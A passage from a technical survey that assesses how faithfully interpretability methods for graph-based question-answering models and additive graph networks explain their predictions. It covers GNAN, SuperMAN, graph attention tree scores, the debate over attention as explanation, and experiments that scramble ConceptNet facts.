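Anyone who runs the system could measure how often the graph changes the answer, because the program computes the text score and the graph score separately before adding them. For each test question, they would record the answer with the highest text score and the answer with the highest total, then calculate the share of questions where the two differ. They would then count how many of these changes corrected a wrong answer, replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or replaced one wrong answer with another.

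The published accuracy figures cannot replace this count. On the in-house test questions of CommonsenseQA, the full system answers about 72 more of the 1,241 questions correctly than RoBERTa alone. The graph might have corrected 72 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 200 and spoiled 128. The two figures also come from separately trained systems, which differ for reasons unrelated to the graph. Even two runs of the counter differ. Both got the same 69% of the questions right, but each also got about 5% right that the other got wrong, which is almost as large as the whole gain from adding the graph.

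Taking both scores from one trained system avoids this noise. The resulting count would not show how well the language model could do without a graph, because the two parts train together and the language model may learn to rely on the graph module for some questions. But it would describe the system that a user is trying to understand. For questions where the graph does not change the choice, it would also help to show the text score's lead next to the graph score's, because a trace explains very little if the text score leads by 4 points and the graph score by 0.04.

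The closest published experiment used QA-GNN. Jiang and colleagues trained its language model and graph module together, then let each one answer alone. On the CommonsenseQA development questions, the graph module got no more than 60% right and the language model at least 70%. The two together did better than a language model trained by itself. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the language model contributes most and the graph plays a supporting role. The graph module's result may overstate the graph's contribution, because QA-GNN's context node brings in information from the text. The counter's context node starts at zero, so it separates text from graph more cleanly. The experiment did not measure how often the graph module changed the answer.

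### A later model that scores paths

Jiang and colleagues cite the counter's success as a reason to look for an even simpler way to use the graph. Their module, SAFE, uses a small network to give a number to each kind of path of one or two edges from a question concept to an answer concept. Like the counter, SAFE receives the relations and the node types but not the concepts themselves. It multiplies each number by the frequency of that kind of path and adds up the results. The module has about 4,700 parameters.

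Two of the counter's limits are less severe in this design. An edge between two question concepts now matters only as part of a path to an answer, so most of the shared material never enters the sum. Path values can also be negative, because they do not pass through a sigmoid. Some cancellation remains, because most of the answers to a CommonsenseQA question have the same relation to one concept and therefore the same kind of path.

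SAFE loses the counter's best property, which is that deleting a path changes the graph score by that path's value. Jiang and colleagues worried that the sum of the path values could become too large or too small, so they pass it through another small network before adding the text score. As a result, nothing in the design guarantees that deleting a path with a positive value lowers the graph score. They recommend judging importance from a table of path values, but these are the inputs to the last network, which can stretch or compress differences before they reach the final score.

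They defend the table as reasonable because paths with relations such as "causes" and "capable of" have high values, while paths with the vague "related to" have low ones. This is evidence of plausibility, and they did not test faithfulness either. The counter's results are a reason for caution, because on Wang and colleagues' list "causes" and "capable of" appear only between question concepts. Any such edge between a question concept and an answer therefore has a soft count of at most 0.0399. The counter scores edges and the other module scores paths, and Wang and colleagues do not say which benchmark their list comes from. Even so, a user who trusted both tables would draw different conclusions from them about which relations support an answer.

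The accuracy figures give no reason to prefer one table to the other. Jiang and colleagues left the counter out of their comparison, but the published results are close. On the in-house CommonsenseQA test, SAFE scored 74.03% and the counter 74.48%. On OpenBookQA, SAFE scored 69.20% and the counter 70.33%. With science facts as additional text on OpenBookQA, SAFE scored 87.13% and the counter 86.67%.

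### In defence of the counter

The best defence of the Graph Soft Counter is that its limits are easy to find. Readers can work out from a short formula and a published list, without running the model, that shared edges cancel out, that concepts are missing and that scores are only positive. QA-GNN's subgraphs also contain edges that every answer shares, but its graph module mixes their effects with everything else across five layers, so no simple subtraction can remove them. Correcting for shared edges in the Graph Soft Counter requires only the soft counts and the numbers of edges.

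The list also lets readers predict specific mistakes. An "is" edge from an answer concept to a question concept, as in "a poodle is a dog", has a soft count of 0.3073. An "is" edge from a question concept to an answer concept, as in "a dog is an animal", has 0.0737. Even if the reverse edge of the second fact had the highest value possible for an unlisted edge, the first fact would add at least 2.7 times as much as the second. So if a question asked what a dog is, and the choices were "poodle" and "animal", the graph module would favour "poodle" based on these facts, and the system would depend on the text score to correct it. A developer could test this prediction with a few dozen similar questions.

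Wang and colleagues have released their code. It would take only small additions to print the soft count for all 140 kinds of edge that the best version uses, instead of the top 30, and to report the text score next to every trace.

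## Graph networks whose output is a sum of node contributions

The Graph Soft Counter's score is an exact sum, but the module does not use the concepts its nodes represent. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) introduces the Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN), an additive model for graphs that does not pass messages. Its output is also an exact sum, but it uses each node's features, such as the type of an atom or the words in a document.

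### One curve per feature and one for distance

GNAN learns a small neural network f_k for each feature k. Each of these networks takes in a single number, so a person can plot it as a curve. Another small network, ρ, takes in the distance between two nodes, meaning the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The graph's score is

graph score = sum over all nodes i and j and all features k of [ ρ(1/(1 + d)) / n_i(d) ] × f_k(x_jk)

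Here x_jk is the value of feature k at node j, d is the distance from j to i, and n_i(d) is the number of nodes at that distance from i. The input to ρ is 1 for the node itself, 1/2 for a neighbour and 0 if no path exists. Dividing by n_i(d) splits a single weight equally among all the nodes at one distance, so fifty neighbours together have the same total weight as one would. For yes-or-no questions, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

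The term f_k(x_jk) does not depend on i, so it can move outside the sum over i:

contribution of node j through feature k = f_k(x_jk) × W_j

W_j is node j's total weight across the graph, and it depends only on the graph's shape. The contributions of all nodes and features sum exactly to the graph score.

### A three-node example

Suppose three nodes form a chain, A–B–C, and each has two features. Suppose also that ρ is 1 for the node itself, 0.6 at a distance of one edge and 0.2 at two. A has a weight of 1 at A, 0.3 at B (where A and C share the 0.6) and 0.2 at C, so its total weight is 1.5. C's total is the same, and B's is 0.6 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.2.

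| Node | f₁ | f₂ | Weight W | Through feature 1 | Through feature 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −4.4 | −2.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **3.7** | **−2.9** | **0.8** |

The same 0.8 can also be split by the node that receives the influence. A gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, B gets 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and C gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Both splits add up to exactly 0.8, but C's contribution is 0 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

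*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GNAN because an irrelevant node can inherit a score from a relevant neighbour. This problem affects the split by receiving node, but not the split by sending node, which is the one the GNAN paper derives. A later paper by some of GNAN's designers uses the receiving split, so users need to check which one their software prints.

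Neither split predicts the effect of deleting a node. If C is deleted, A no longer shares its weight at B, and A and B both end up with a weight of 1.6. The score becomes 2 × 1.6 − 1 × 1.6 = 1.6, which is double its previous value, even though C's contribution was zero. The sending split does predict the effect of changing a node's features while keeping the edges in place. Giving B feature values for which both curves are zero raises the score by exactly 2.2.

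### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six other graph networks on 13 tasks, and GNAN came first or second on nine. On Tolokers, where the task is to predict which crowd workers were banned, GNAN scored 84.5 and the best competitor scored 83.8. On PubMed, a network of papers about diabetes, GNAN scored 86.9% and the best competitor scored 88.4%. The researchers concluded that some real-world graph problems are simpler than people expected.

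Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues got much less favourable results when they reran GNAN for their own paper. The first four rows of the table give accuracy for 2024 and AUROC for 2026 (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). The last two give prediction errors for molecular properties, where lower is better.

| Dataset | GNAN, 2024 | Best other network, 2024 | GNAN, 2026 | Best ordinary GNN, 2026 |
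|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 72.2% | 73.1% | 0.751 | 0.868 |
| NCI1 | 76.9% | 80.5% | 0.651 | 0.868 |
| Proteins | 73.2% | 73.9% | 0.821 | 0.811 |
| PTC | 64.9% | 67.1% | 0.501 | 0.593 |
| QM9, α | 4.28 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.44 |
| QM9, μ | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Differences in training or input features could explain why GNAN's error on α went from slightly below the best competitor's to six times as large between the two papers. The papers may also measure the QM9 properties on different scales, but that can't explain the change. The 2026 paper promotes a rival to GNAN, but the ordinary GNNs also outperform that rival on most real datasets. The claim that GNAN matches ordinary networks therefore looks doubtful for molecules.

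### What the plots revealed

In the Mutagenicity data, each graph is a molecule, each node is an atom, and the task is to predict whether the molecule causes mutations. The only features are 14 atom types, so a chart of 14 values, a distance curve and a constant describe the whole model. In the chart, calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, while nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly. The distance curve shows that far-away atoms matter less. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that chemists could use such a chart for debugging. For example, if they knew that calcium was protective, they could spot the model's mistake and correct it.

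For PubMed, the curves showed that the model relies mostly on a paper's near neighbours in the citation network. A high frequency of the word "insulin" strongly affected the model's prediction of which type of diabetes a paper covers, while a low frequency had little effect.

### SuperMAN and groups of features

GNAN cannot learn a rule in which the effect of one feature depends on another feature of the same node. *SUPERMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) proves this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) would have to be above some threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two.

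SuperMAN takes in a set of graphs and handles each one with a component called ExtGNAN. ExtGNAN lets one network process a group of features together, which makes "exclusive or" easy to learn. SuperMAN can also combine several graphs in the same way. However, the importance score is then only for the group, with no exact way to divide it among the members.

In one test, they predicted Crohn's disease from 17 biomarkers, mostly from blood tests, using data from 8,567 people who later developed it and as many controls. Each biomarker's results over time formed one graph. With every biomarker separate, the model's area under the precision-recall curve was 79.66%, lower than that of four of the eight competing models. With the biomarkers in seven groups based on medical knowledge, it was 83.93%, just above the best competitor's 83.36%. But three of the five groupings they tried did worse than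 no grouping.

SuperMAN adds up its importance scores to get its output, so Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the scores "faithful by construction" in their paper. However, the most detailed explanations describe a different model from the most accurate one. The researchers trained a separate version with single-biomarker groups to show that platelets raise the predicted risk and lymphocytes lower it. The most accurate version, which scored 83.93, gives no separate score for lymphocytes because it groups them with five other white-blood-cell measurements.

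### The Dual-Channel GNN

Some rules, such as "more red nodes than blue ones", are easy to write as a sum but hard to show as a subgraph. Others depend on a shape, such as a ring. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (ICML 2025) introduced the Dual-Channel GNN, which has a channel for each kind of rule. One channel is a self-explainable GNN that selects a subgraph. The other sums the features of all the nodes and applies a linear classifier. A small network combines the two outputs and learns how much to use each channel, so only the linear channel is a sum over nodes.

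In the TopoFeature test, the network had to recognize graphs that contain both a cycle and at least two red nodes. The linear channel learned an average threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which for whole numbers means "at least two". The other channel then only had to detect the cycle. Switching off either channel reduced accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

They also measured faithfulness with a score that combines sufficiency and necessity. They divided the score for randomly shuffled explanations by the score for the real ones, so 0 is ideal and 1 means the explanations are no better than random. They used two self-explainable GNNs, GSAT and SMGNN, as the first channel.

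| Network | TopoFeature, alone | TopoFeature, with linear channel | GOODMotif, alone | GOODMotif, with linear channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GSAT | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |

The second channel made a large difference for SMGNN on TopoFeature but hardly changed the average for GSAT. The designers point out that GSAT's ratio improved when they removed edges equal to 5% of the graph's size (from 0.27 to 0.05) or 10% (from 0.48 to 0.12), but worsened at 1%. They suggest that removing 1% may be too small a change to alter the answer. This explanation is plausible for graphs with at most 80 nodes, but they offered it only after seeing the results.

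On GOODMotif, the label depends only on a shape, and the networks correctly ignored the linear channel. SMGNN's explanations were still no better than random, even though 93% of its predictions were right. A second channel can handle a part of the task that doesn't suit subgraphs, but it doesn't fix the subgraph explanation when the whole task depends on shapes.

The linear channel also helped find shortcuts. On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, the designers added a feature that lets the channel count nodes. The channel then reached an F1 score of 99%, mainly by checking whether a molecule had fewer than about 13 atoms. The subgraphs highlighted by an ordinary self-explainable GNN had not made clear what rule that GNN was using.

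### Correlated features can share credit in several ways

When a model's output is an exact sum, users can see each term, but training might have produced very different terms that predict almost as accurately. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* illustrates this with artificial data in which one input, X₅, is almost exactly the square of another, X₃. The true formula uses X₅. A model given X₁, X₅ and X₆ had a test error of 0.528, and a model given X₃ instead of X₅ had 0.539. With a spread of about 0.01 between runs, the two models were almost equally accurate even though they credited different inputs.

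*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models that contradict each other. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, because four training methods produced very similar curves on its housing data. That conclusion excludes strongly correlated features, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, because the data determine the sum of their two terms but not how to divide it between them.

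Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read GNAN's PubMed curves for "children" as showing that papers on type 1 diabetes seldom mention the word. This would be surprising, since type 1 often begins in childhood. The curves show only how the model uses "children" alongside 499 other words, including "young". If the model already uses related words as evidence for type 1, it could count "children" as evidence against it, even if the word is common in those papers. Counting how often "children" appears in each class would show whether their reading is correct.

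*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes one remedy, penalizing correlation between the terms during training. On the artificial data above, the model trained with this penalty selected the three correct inputs. But the choice between two identical inputs is arbitrary, and uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other nonlinearly.

The GNAN paper suggests retraining on resampled data and plotting the range of results, and it reports doing this 200 times for the distance curve on Mutagenicity. Doing the same for the feature curves would reveal credit that shifts between runs, but it could miss an arbitrary split of credit that the training method produces every time.

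### Contributions depend on a baseline

The chart for Mutagenicity sets each atom type's value to zero when an atom is not of that type, and puts the remainder in a constant of −5.6672. According to GNAN's formula, this constant applies to every atom and is multiplied by the atom's weight, W. A positive bar therefore does not mean that the atom's full contribution is positive. An atom type with a charted value of +2 would contribute (2 − 5.6672) × W, or about −3.67 × W. The chart is reliable for comparing two atom types in the same position, because the constant cancels.

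The heights of the curves are also partly arbitrary. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that doubling every feature curve and halving the distance curve leaves all predictions unchanged. Their own model, AMIGA, gives each node separate terms for its features, the small patterns it belongs to (such as triangles), and the interaction between the two. They measure each term relative to its average over the training graphs, weighting every graph equally so that large molecules do not dominate the average.

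For one molecule, the three totals were −0.70, +0.12 and −2.25. With a constant of 0.67, they add up to the score of −2.16. The totals are unique under this baseline convention, but another baseline would give different totals and the same score. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues switched baselines in one experiment to compare the learned terms with known ones, and the predictions did not change.

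### Patterns that a sum cannot represent

GNAN uses the distances between nodes but not the pattern of connections among them. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues describe two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two. Only one of the graphs contains triangles, but if all the nodes have the same features, GNAN must give both graphs the same score.

GNAN also cannot give an atom a different value depending on what its neighbours are. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show a molecule in which GNAN highlights an NO₂ group, a well-known cause of mutations. But the charted value for nitrogen is slightly negative wherever nitrogen occurs, and its neighbours can change only the weight given to that value. The model has therefore not learned that nitrogen bonded to two oxygens is dangerous, although the highlighting could suggest that it has.

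Grouping features, as ExtGNAN does, helps with interactions within a node but not between nodes. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Ex-GraphRAG*, which shares an author with GNAN. When the system searched several steps into a knowledge graph, their grouped version of GNAN, used with a language model, ranked a correct answer first for 29.3% of biomedical questions, compared with 34.1% for an ordinary GNN. They describe the gap as a trade-off for an exact decomposition. On Mutagenicity, AMIGA's patterns and interactions raise AUROC from GNAN's 0.751 to 0.828, while the best ordinary GNN reaches 0.868.

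## Attention over knowledge-graph paths, and the experiment that scrambled the graph

KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN can represent patterns of connection that an additive network cannot. Their importance scores are attention weights, and their developers present the highest ones as a "reasoning path", a chain of facts leading from the question to the answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such weights explain a model's output. Knowledge graphs also allow a blunter test, which is to replace their facts with false ones.

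### How graph attention computes its weights

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the best-known form of graph attention, the graph attention network or GAT. In each layer, the network multiplies every node's vector h by a matrix W, whose values it learned in training. The result, W h_j, is the message that node j sends. For each node i, a small network then computes a score e_ij for every neighbour j from the two nodes' messages, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

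weight_ij = exp(e_ij) / [ sum of exp(e_ik) over all neighbours k of i ]

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of the messages, after a fixed nonlinear function σ:

new h_i = σ( sum of weight_ij × W h_j over all neighbours j of i )

Suppose that dog has the neighbours bone, tail and animal, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so bone's weight is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. In this invented example, each message is a single number. (A real GAT also counts each node as its own neighbour and usually computes several sets of weights side by side.)

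| Neighbour | Score | Weight | Message | Weight × message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| tail | 1 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.98 |
| animal | 0 | 0.090 | −3 | −0.27 |
| **Sum** | | **1.000** | | **0.78** |

Bone has two thirds of the weight but contributes the least, because its message is close to zero. Animal has the lowest weight, but it is the only neighbour that lowers the sum. The contributions in the last column do not predict the effect of a deletion either. Deleting bone, which contributes only 0.07, raises the sum by 1.34, from 0.78 to 2.12, because softmax then divides all the weight between tail (0.731) and animal (0.269).

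Further layers make the weights harder to interpret. In the second layer, the weight on tail applies to a vector that already mixes in tail's neighbours, although a diagram would show that weight on the edge between tail and dog. Veličković and colleagues claimed only that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

### From weights to reasoning paths

KagNet attends to whole paths instead of neighbours. An LSTM, a network that processes sequences, turns each path of up to three edges between a question concept and an answer concept into a vector. KagNet then assigns one set of attention weights to the paths between each pair of concepts and another set to the pairs themselves. To explain an answer, Lin and colleagues pick the pairs with the highest weights and then the one or two highest-weighted paths for each pair. In a case study, they found that these paths were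 closely related to the inference and that an irrelevant concept, "fountain", had little weight, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible.

These weights can be misleading because of how they are computed. Softmax normalizes path weights within each pair of concepts, so if only one path connects a pair, its weight is 1 no matter what the path contains. The weight of a pair depends on the text and the two concepts but not on the paths between them, and it multiplies a vector that combines path and text information. A pair could therefore have a high weight because of the text alone. KagNet also runs two rounds of message passing before it encodes the paths, so a path's vector includes information from concepts that are not on the path.

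Each layer of MHGRN also attends to whole paths. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, define the weight of a path as proportional to

exp[ f(type of first concept, text) + sum of δ(relation, text) + sum of τ(relation, next relation) + g(type of last concept, text) ]

Here f, g and δ are small networks, and τ is a table with one number for each pair of successive relations. The table helps the model avoid illogical sequences, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. To display a reasoning path, the program picks the answer concept with the highest weight in the readout, then the highest-weighted path length, and finally the highest-weighted path of that length ending at that concept.

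Feng and colleagues give the example of a path from "child" to "classroom" by AtLocation, and from there to "schoolroom" by Synonym. The formula for the path's weight uses the relations and the types of the two end concepts, but not "classroom". If ConceptNet also linked "child" to "schoolroom" through "schoolhouse" with the same two relations, both paths would have the same weight, and the choice of which one to display would be arbitrary. A reader is likely to see "classroom" as the most important part of the explanation, but the layer computes its message from the first concept and the relations, so replacing "classroom" with any other concept would not change the message.

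The displayed path may also have very little of the total weight. If forty paths of the chosen length lead to "schoolroom" with similar weights, the top one has about 3% of the total.

For QA-GNN, Yasunaga and colleagues trace high attention weights from the context node to the question concepts and on towards the answer. Softmax compares only the edges at a single node, so a chain of high weights shows which edges scored well against others at the same node. It does not show how much of the answer's score came through that chain. Wang and colleagues also pruned most of the layers that compute these weights without losing accuracy.

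### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with models that classify text. In a typical model, an encoder turns each word into a vector that reflects the word and those around it. The model then computes a softmax weight for each word and predicts from the weighted sum of the vectors. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

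Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 when the encoder read the whole text in both directions and about 0.65 when it handled each word separately.

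For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. In one negative review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights for positive cases did change the prediction, probably because a few words identify the disease.

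Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights reflect the importance of the vectors that go into the attention layer, whatever those vectors represent. In models that attend to sentences, they removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random one, rescaling the remaining weights each time. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items until the decision changed, either in order of attention weight or in an order based on gradients. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

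Attention did much better without an encoder, ranking items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors. Message passing has a similar effect on the nodes of a graph, so attention in KagNet and QA-GNN may have the same problem, although Serrano and Smith tested only text classifiers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to replacing the attention weights in a finished model. The rest of the model had trained together with its attention layer, so inserting weights picked separately for each text does not show that any real model would behave that way. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

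They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On a set of news articles, the F1 score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped that dataset. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much its weights vary anyway. For negative diabetes cases the weights varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less remarkable.
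- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights.
- They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions with weights as different as possible. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets with no real loss in F1. Its weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes records.

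The last result partly supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention, but they think attention weights can still be useful as plausible explanations.

Later papers questioned the trained copy. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the second model must repeat the first one's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. It adds that very different weights could be another legitimate explanation, and that nobody can rule this out without knowing what the good explanations are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce weights different from the first model's on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

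The low correlations are the firmest result, because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the work convincing. The alternative weights are weaker evidence, because a second model that reaches the same predictions with different weights may use different words. Both sets of weights could then be faithful, each to its own model.

Lin and colleagues published the numbers needed to apply Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test to KagNet. Removing attention over paths lowered accuracy on the in-house CommonsenseQA test from 57.16% to 56.05%, a difference of about 14 of the 1,241 questions, and lowered accuracy on the development questions by 2.2 points. The path weights help a little, but the network answers most questions just as well without them.

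### Attention weights in graph networks

People who use GAT's weights as explanations have usually averaged each edge's weights over all the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, replace the average with a calculation that follows each message to the node whose prediction needs explaining. They draw the computation as a tree, with that node at the root and a new level of neighbours for each layer. An edge can appear in the tree several times:

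score of edge = sum over its appearances of [ its weight × product of the weights on the rest of the route to the root ]

In their example, the network has two layers and the target is node 27. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, where its message reaches the target directly. In the first layer, the edge has a weight of 0.9, but its message must then pass through node 27's edge to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

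Averaging would give a similar score, 0.575, but it can badly overstate the importance of distant edges. Suppose an edge into node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, so it would look more important than the edge from node 40 to node 27. But its tree score is only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, because its second message never reaches the target.

Shin and colleagues tested both scores on seven networks of documents. They weakened one edge at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and the edge scores for two-layer models on three of the seven networks. GATv2 is a later version of GAT with a more flexible scoring function.

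| Dataset | GAT, tree score | GAT, average | GATv2, tree score | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| PubMed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Across all the datasets and both model depths, the tree score's correlation was 0.69 to 0.88 for GAT, but only 0.03 to 0.27 for GATv2. The tree score was better than the average at finding the edges that changed GATv2's predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.96 versus 0.62 on Cora. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation. Their results support this for GAT, but for GATv2 the score is a poor measure of how much an edge matters.

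The way Shin and colleagues weakened the edges may be part of the reason. They set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, but the edge still gets some weight because exp(0) = 1. In the dog example, animal's score is already 0, so this would not change it, and an edge with a negative score would gain weight. If GATv2 often produces scores near or below zero, the test could miss important edges. Removing the edges completely would avoid this, but they wanted to keep the input similar to what the model had seen in training.

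The tree score corrects for the mixing between layers, but it too leaves out the messages. It therefore measures weights rather than contributions, and would still rank bone above tail in the example.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, address a different weakness. They found that adding a few edges or a node to a graph can change both GAT's prediction and the neighbours with the highest weights. They propose a replacement for the attention weights that must meet four conditions:

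1. Its highest-weighted neighbours are mostly the same as in the original attention.
2. These neighbours stay mostly the same when small changes disturb the weights.
3. Its predictions are close to the original model's.
4. These predictions also stay close under small changes.

The third condition is necessary because two sets of weights can rank the neighbours identically and still produce different outputs. Hu and colleagues give the example of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049).

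They treat stability as an important part of faithfulness, but none of the four conditions tests whether the model relied on the highest-weighted neighbours. The first even requires the new weights to keep the old ranking, including any mistakes in it. In their opening example, the added edges also changed the prediction, and an explanation should change when the basis for the prediction changes.

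### Scrambling the graph

All these tests leave the graph unchanged. Raman, Chan and colleagues changed the facts in it in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020, presented at ICLR 2021). They reasoned that if a model uses a knowledge graph as a person would, it should do worse when the facts no longer make sense.

They trained each model on the true ConceptNet and then froze it, so that it could not adapt to what followed. Next they altered every edge in the graph and ran the test questions again. One of the models was MHGRN. The other was a relation network (RN), a simpler model that also uses attention to combine paths. Both used the language model BERT-Base. Four of the alterations follow simple rules:

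- **Relation swapping** picks two edges at random and exchanges their relations.
- **Relation replacement** gives an edge the relation that a separate model rates as least plausible for its two concepts.
- **Edge rewiring** moves one end of an edge to a concept that was not a neighbour of the other end.
- **Edge deletion** removes edges until only ten are left in the whole graph.

The fifth alteration uses a policy that Raman and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). At each step, the policy picks an edge and replaces its relation with one of the least plausible alternatives. Its reward is higher when the frozen model's answers stay closer to the correct ones, so training favors false graphs that still work for this particular model.

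| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 56.87% | 57.21% | 66.80% | 68.00% |
| Relation swapping | 53.42% | 53.42% | 67.00% | 67.30% |
| Relation replacement | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.60% | 67.00% |
| Edge deletion | 52.21% | 51.00% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
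| Learned policy | 55.21% | 55.52% | 67.30% | 67.70% |
| No graph (text-only model) | 53.41% | 53.41% | 62.00% | 62.00% |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN scored six points higher than the text-only model, and no alteration to the graph lowered its accuracy by more than one point. When edge deletion left only ten edges in all of ConceptNet, the model had no facts to use for almost all questions, yet it still scored 67.6%. The facts available at test time therefore explain very little of the six points, which is a simpler explanation for the small drops than false facts being as useful as true ones.

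A control experiment supports this. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph module's output with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%, 4.4 points above the text-only model. Most of the graph's apparent benefit must therefore come from something other than the module's output. Training alongside a graph module may have improved the language model, or the separately trained text-only model may have scored low by chance. A path from MHGRN is a poor explanation for most OpenBookQA answers, whatever its weight, because the model would usually have given the same answer without it.

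Raman and colleagues conclude that the altered graphs still contained useful information, because these graphs did slightly better than the zeros. This is doubtful, since graphs with almost no edges still beat the zeros by 1.2 points. MHGRN can use the vectors of the answer concepts even when all their edges are gone, but not when its whole output is replaced with zeros. The final network also probably never received these zeros as input during training.

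The graph mattered more on CommonsenseQA. All four simple rules for altering it erased MHGRN's gain over the text-only model, and deleting edges made MHGRN do worse than that model. When Raman and colleagues altered the graph gradually, replacing relations had erased the gain by the time 60% of the edges were changed. The frozen model therefore relied on the edges and their relations.

With the learned policy's graph, MHGRN kept 2.1 of the 3.8 points it had gained from the true graph. A separate model rated the plausibility of the policy's facts at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as relation replacement (0.33) and far below the true graph (0.94). Yet MHGRN scored 55.5% with the policy's graph and 52.2% with the relation-replacement graph. It responds to the pattern of relation labels, and some patterns help the model even though the facts they express are nonsense.

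This is good evidence that the models do not need the facts' meaning. It fits the Graph Soft Counter's success with relation types alone and Aglionby and Teufel's finding that a subgraph from another question works almost as well. But the policy had to search for its graph, and the results with the simple rules show that an arbitrary false graph does not work on CommonsenseQA.

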